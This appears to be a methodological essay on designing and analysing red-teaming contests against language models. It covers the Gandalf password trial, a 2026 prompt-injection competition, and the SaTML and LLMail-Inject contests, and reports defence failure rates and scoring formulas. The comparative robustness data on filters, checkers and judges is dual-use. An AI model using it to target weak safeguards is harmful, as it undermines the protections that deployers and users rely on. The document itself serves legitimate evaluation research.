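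Random assignment determines which model each attacker gets, but attackers still decide how long to keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success on two equally robust models. One replies in seconds, and its attackers give up after 20 attempts. The other is a slow agent, and its attackers give up after five. Even with random assignment, 36% of attackers fail on the fast model and 77% on the slow one. The assigned model does cause this gap, but by affecting how long attackers persist, not through its safeguards. The analysis therefore still needs survival curves and bounds for attackers who quit, and judge errors and shared templates remain a problem.

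### The Gandalf trial

Pfister and colleagues analysed a version of the password game Gandalf that ran as a randomised trial from 1 October to 7 November 2024. It collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in 36,286 sessions. The game assigned each player at random to one of three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications (a general assistant, a summariser or a chatbot for talking about wizards). Each level's description hinted at the defence but did not name the model. These models are now old, so the trial matters mainly for its design.

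Every player started with an undefended tutorial. The second level added a short instruction to keep the password secret. The next three levels came in random order, each with a different defence: a keyword filter, a checker (a second call to the same model, which could block the reply) or long, detailed instructions. The last level combined all of these.

The attacker failure rate is the share of sessions that end without the password, so a higher rate means a stronger defence. These are the rates for the general assistant:

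| Defence | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| Keyword filter | 52% | 66% | 43% |
| Checker | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Long instructions | 82% | 88% | 93% |

GPT-4 has the lowest failure rate with the keyword filter and the highest with the long instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo does better than GPT-4 with the filter but much worse with the checker, perhaps because the checker runs on the same model and GPT-3.5 Turbo was a poor judge of its own replies. A ranking of the three models therefore has to specify which defence was used.

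### Who reaches the later levels

Players had to beat the second level to reach the middle ones. It stopped 38% of those who faced GPT-4o mini and 20% of those who faced GPT-4, so the groups that got past it differ even though the original groups did not. Randomisation balances groups at assignment, but any later filter that depends on the model can unbalance them again.

Several comparisons still hold despite this. The second level is almost free of selection, because between 83% and 90% of players passed the tutorial, whichever model and application they had. Later results can also be calculated as a share of everyone who started the second level. For the keyword filter, multiplying the share who beat the short instruction by the share who then beat the filter gives 0.79 × 0.48 = 38% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4o mini and 46% for GPT-4. For the long instructions, the same calculation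 gives 14%, 7% and 6%. GPT-4 still goes from easiest to break to hardest, or at least tied with GPT-4o mini, so selection at the second level does not explain the reversal. The products are approximate, because the published rates combine players who met a defence first, second or third and leave out anyone who stopped between levels.

The average number of levels solved also covers everybody who was playing:

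| Application | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Summarising texts | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| Talking about wizards | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |

GPT-4o mini was the hardest to beat in all three applications. But the average mixes the defences together and hides the reversal.

The random order of the middle levels was meant to make their defences comparable, but the comparison is exact only for the first middle level each player met. After that, players who reach the keyword filter may have just beaten the long instructions, while players who reach the long instructions have beaten an easier defence.

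Two changes during the trial also matter. Until 23 October, the game gave GPT-3.5 Turbo to 60% of new players and GPT-4 to 10%. Pfister and colleagues then changed these shares to 25% and 37.5% to add players to the smaller groups. If later players were more skilled, a pooled comparison would make GPT-4 look weaker than it was. An analyst can compare players within each period, or weight them by the assignment probabilities, which are known exactly in a trial. The second change fixed a bug that, until 21 October, put a wrong password alongside the real one in the general assistant's long instructions. Pfister and colleagues doubt that the bug had much effect, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's players were more likely to encounter it than GPT-4's.

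Researchers running a trial still have to decide who counts as an attacker. According to the main text, 2.9% of the players who tried the last level of the general assistant beat it, but the table of failure rates implies that 19% beat it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22% with GPT-4 and none with GPT-4o mini. The 2.9% equals the share of all players who solved the last level (0.7%) divided by the share who solved the middle ones (24.4%), and the same division reproduces the published figures for the other two applications. The denominator therefore apparently includes people who qualified for the last level but never tried it, and counting them as failed attackers makes a defence look several times as strong.

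### Random names and a random default

Participants in the 2026 prompt injection competition chose their own targets, but the model preselected for each of them was effectively random. The site preselected the first model in an alphabetical list, and Dziemian and colleagues drew the models' false names separately for each participant. The separate names also meant that a chat-room tip about an easy target would have sent other people to a different model. Participants could still switch freely, learn which of their own 13 names were easy targets, and perhaps recognise a model by its style.

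Such a default could serve as an *instrument*, something that shifts people's choice of target and affects their success only through that choice. Dziemian and colleagues do not report such an analysis, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a contest has two models, Spruce and Walnut, and preselects each for 1,000 people. The outcome is whether a person breaks the first model they attack within ten attempts.

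| First model attacked | Spruce preselected | Walnut preselected |
|---|---|---|
| Spruce | 150 breaks by 900 people | 90 breaks by 300 people |
| Walnut | 5 breaks by 100 people | 95 breaks by 700 people |

Among people who attack whichever model the site preselects (statisticians call them *compliers*), Walnut is the weaker model, even though pooling the columns gives it a lower success rate than Spruce (12.5% against 20%). The default was random, so both columns contain the same kinds of people, and subtracting one column from the other isolates the compliers. Preselecting Spruce led 600 more people to attack it and produced 60 more breaks, so 10% of compliers broke Spruce. The same subtraction for Walnut gives 90 breaks by 600 people, or 15%. Spruce's pooled rate is higher because 300 strong attackers chose it whatever the default was, and 30% of them succeeded.

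For any model j, the calculation is

complier success rate = (b₁ − b₀) / (a₁ − a₀),

where a is the share of people who attack j first, b is the share who attack j first and break it, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for people who did and did not have j preselected. It depends on four assumptions:

- *The default was random.* The design makes this plausible, and an analyst can check that people with different defaults had similar records in earlier contests.
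- *The default changed what people attacked.* If nearly everyone ignored it, the denominator would be close to zero and the estimate worthless.
- *The default affected success only through the choice of target.* This could fail if people try harder on a model they picked themselves. It would certainly fail for results over the whole contest, because practice on the default model helps against later ones.
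- *Nobody avoided a model because it was preselected.* Otherwise the subtraction would mix people who moved towards the model with people who moved away from it.

With 13 models, it is also necessary to assume that the people who attack Gemini 2.5 Pro first only if it is preselected resemble those who attack Claude Opus 4.5 first only if it is preselected. This is more plausible for first targets than for later ones, because participants began without knowing which model was which.

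The analysis would need each participant's list of names, the default, and the time of every attempt. Even with that data, it would be imprecise, because 464 participants would give only about 36 for each default. If 60% of them kept it, each model's estimate would rest on roughly 21 people, and a success rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Drawing a new default for every scenario would supply far more data with almost no extra work.

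### Blocks of assigned targets

Full random assignment also requires many people if each person attacks only one model. If 20% of attackers break one model and 30% break another, a study needs about 290 attackers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Thirteen models would require nearly 3,800 people.

A better plan gives each person a small *block* of models in random order. For 13 models, blocks of four work especially well. If the models are numbered from 0 to 12, block k contains models k, k + 1, k + 3 and k + 9, starting again from 0 after 12. This makes 13 blocks, with each model in four of them and every pair of models together in exactly one. With 464 participants, about 36 people would get each block, and each model would have about 143 attackers. Most models in the 2026 competition had between 130 and 160 attackers without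 any assignment, so the average participant would attack about as many models as before.

Within a block, the same people attack all four models, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The overlapping blocks also link every model to every other, as a joint statistical model requires. Randomising the order in which each person attacks the models spreads the effect of practice evenly but doesn't remove it, because an attacker may reuse a template from the first model on the second. Using only each person's first target avoids this but discards three quarters of the data. The organiser should also assign the scenarios, or people will choose different ones for different models.

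Models added late, such as o3 and GPT-5.1, need their own comparison group. When a new model joins, the organiser can randomly assign some participants to it and others to an older model that they have not yet attacked. Both groups then have the same experience and attack on the same date. The organiser could also release the models to different participants in different orders, so that every model comes late in the order for some participants.

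### Budgets and minimum effort

An equal budget, such as 20 attempts per target, stops a few persistent people from dominating a model's count. It also sets the number of attempts in the estimand before anyone sees the results. But some people may not use their full budget, and testing with a low limit provides little evidence of how a model would hold up against a determined attacker.

A required minimum number of attempts could discourage attackers from leaving early. The organiser might pay only those who either break each assigned model or make ten attempts on it. But people who have lost interest might send ten careless messages, and in the log they would look like attackers who tried hard and failed. If they had simply left early, their data would have been recognisable as censored. Paying by the hour has a similar weakness. Human reviewers could read a random sample of unsuccessful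 attempts and withhold payment for filler, although it is not always easy to tell a bad idea from a lazy one.

Paying attackers for first breaks rewards results and needs no such check, but it steers them toward models that are easier to break. If an hour's work has a 50% chance of breaking one model and a 5% chance of breaking another, a flat $100 prize is worth an average of $50 an hour on the first and $5 on the second.

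### How scoring rules steer effort

Two contests with published rules tried to counteract this pull. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest in which teams hid a secret in a model's instructions and other teams tried to extract it. There were 44 defences, built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, and each registered team got $20 of credit for queries. Attackers could practise freely against every defence with dummy secrets before using scored attempts. A team that extracted the real secret after c scored conversations earned

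[max(0, 1050 − 50c) + bonus] × 0.85ⁿ.

The bonus was 200, 100 or 50 points for the first three teams (with more generous rules at the start), and n was the number of teams that had extracted that secret. Each part of the formula steers effort in a different way:

- The 50-point charge discourages experiments in scored conversations. By the twenty-first, the base score is zero, so most teams have little reason to go on.
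- Free practice moves those experiments elsewhere. A success rate from scored conversations alone would mostly measure how well teams could repeat an attack that they had already perfected.
- The factor 0.85ⁿ takes 15% off a defence's value each time another team breaks it, which draws attackers to defences that few have broken.

Each team's total score counted all but two of the defences, so teams also had an incentive to attack nearly every one. Even so, the 65 teams that attacked tried only 1,186 of the 2,860 possible combinations of team and defence.

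Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, report on a contest with no charge for failure. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. Each target combined one of two models with a defence and a way of selecting emails. The score for solving a target was

max(0.75, 0.95ʳ) × 0.85ˢ,

where r is the number of teams that solved it earlier and s is the total number that solved it. The floor of 0.75 was there so that latecomers would not give up on targets that others had already solved. The second factor mattered much more. On one leaderboard, 23 teams had solved a target that paired the Phi-3 model with a text classifier, and three had solved one that paired GPT-4o mini with a language model as judge. The harder target was worth about 26 times as much.

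Both contests reduced a target's value by 15% with every solution. If one target takes ten times as long to break as another, the two are worth about the same per hour of work once the easier one has 14 more solutions. This evens out attackers' attention without anyone having to know in advance which targets are hard. But it also makes the choice of target depend on robustness, and it leads people to attack the hardest targets late in the contest, when they have had the most practice.

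Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that raw success rates depended partly on where teams spent their effort, and prefer the *team success rate*, the share of teams attempting a target that eventually solved it. For GPT-4o mini, on targets where the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email, this rate was 60% against the text classifier, 32% against the judge and 17% against all defences combined. Each team counts once, however many messages it sent, but the teams still chose what to attempt. If stronger teams were more likely to attempt the judge, randomly assigned teams would have done worse against it, and the real gap between the defences would be wider than the measured one. The ranking of the defences stayed similar among teams that had solved several targets, which suggests that it did not result from the teams' choice of targets.

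They also report the average number of submissions before a team's first success, which was 89 for the classifier and 506 for the judge. Like attacks per exploit, this average leaves out everyone who never succeeded.

### What assignment costs

People enter contests partly because they enjoy choosing their own challenge. Gandalf's players could return to the ordinary game at any time, and once every visitor started in the trial, only about 30% of all prompts went to its levels. Contestants who dislike their assigned targets may leave, and those with the hardest targets have the most reason to do so. Their leaving would make the random groups unequal again, and the organiser would have to analyse everyone as assigned or report only bounds.

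Random assignment also keeps experts away from the models where they are most useful. In an open contest, all of the 50 most active participants can attack the hardest model. If each participant were assigned four of the 13 models, about 15 of those 50 would attack it, and chance could give one model nine of them and another 22. Claude Opus 4.5 had only about 60 breaks in the 2026 competition, and with fewer experts it might have had almost none. A developer who wants to find and repair weaknesses would lose more from this than a reader who wants a fair ranking.

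As a compromise, the organiser can run the contest in two stages, ranking the models on a first stage with assigned targets and then opening every model to everyone to search for weaknesses. The organiser can also measure participants' skill before the start and spread the experts evenly across the models. For the red-teaming programme in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), applicants answered open-ended questions, and Claude 3 Opus graded them from 1 to 5 on effort, skill and ethics. The organisers used the grades to decide whom to admit. A contest could instead group participants by such a grade and assign them to models at random within each group. Even a crude grade does no harm, because the assignment within each group is still random.

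### What to log

Organisers who can't assign targets can still record the data a later analyst would need. Most of it is easy to collect during a contest but impossible to recover afterwards.

- *Attacker:* a permanent anonymous identifier, team membership, date of entry, any measure of skill from before the contest, and whether the person uses scripts.
- *Choice of target:* the models and scenarios available at each decision, the order on the screen, the default, and whether the person chose the target or received it. For assigned targets, the log also needs the assignment probabilities and the date of any change to them.
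- *Incentives:* the points or money that each target offered at that moment, and the leaderboard the attacker could see.
- *Target:* the exact version and settings of the model, its filters, and any outages.
- *Attempt:* the start and end times, the full text of the attack and the response, and whether it was practice or scored. The log should include attempts that nobody submitted.
- *Verdict:* every judge's score, the judge's version, appeals and human labels, with a link to all the attempts that contributed. In the SaTML contest, some teams extracted a secret one character at a time over several conversations, and only the last one counted as a success.
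- *Departure:* whether the attacker broke the target, switched, used up the budget, ran out of time or gave up, with a one-question survey for those who gave up.
- *Outside help:* the source of any borrowed template, and an estimate of the hours spent away from the platform.
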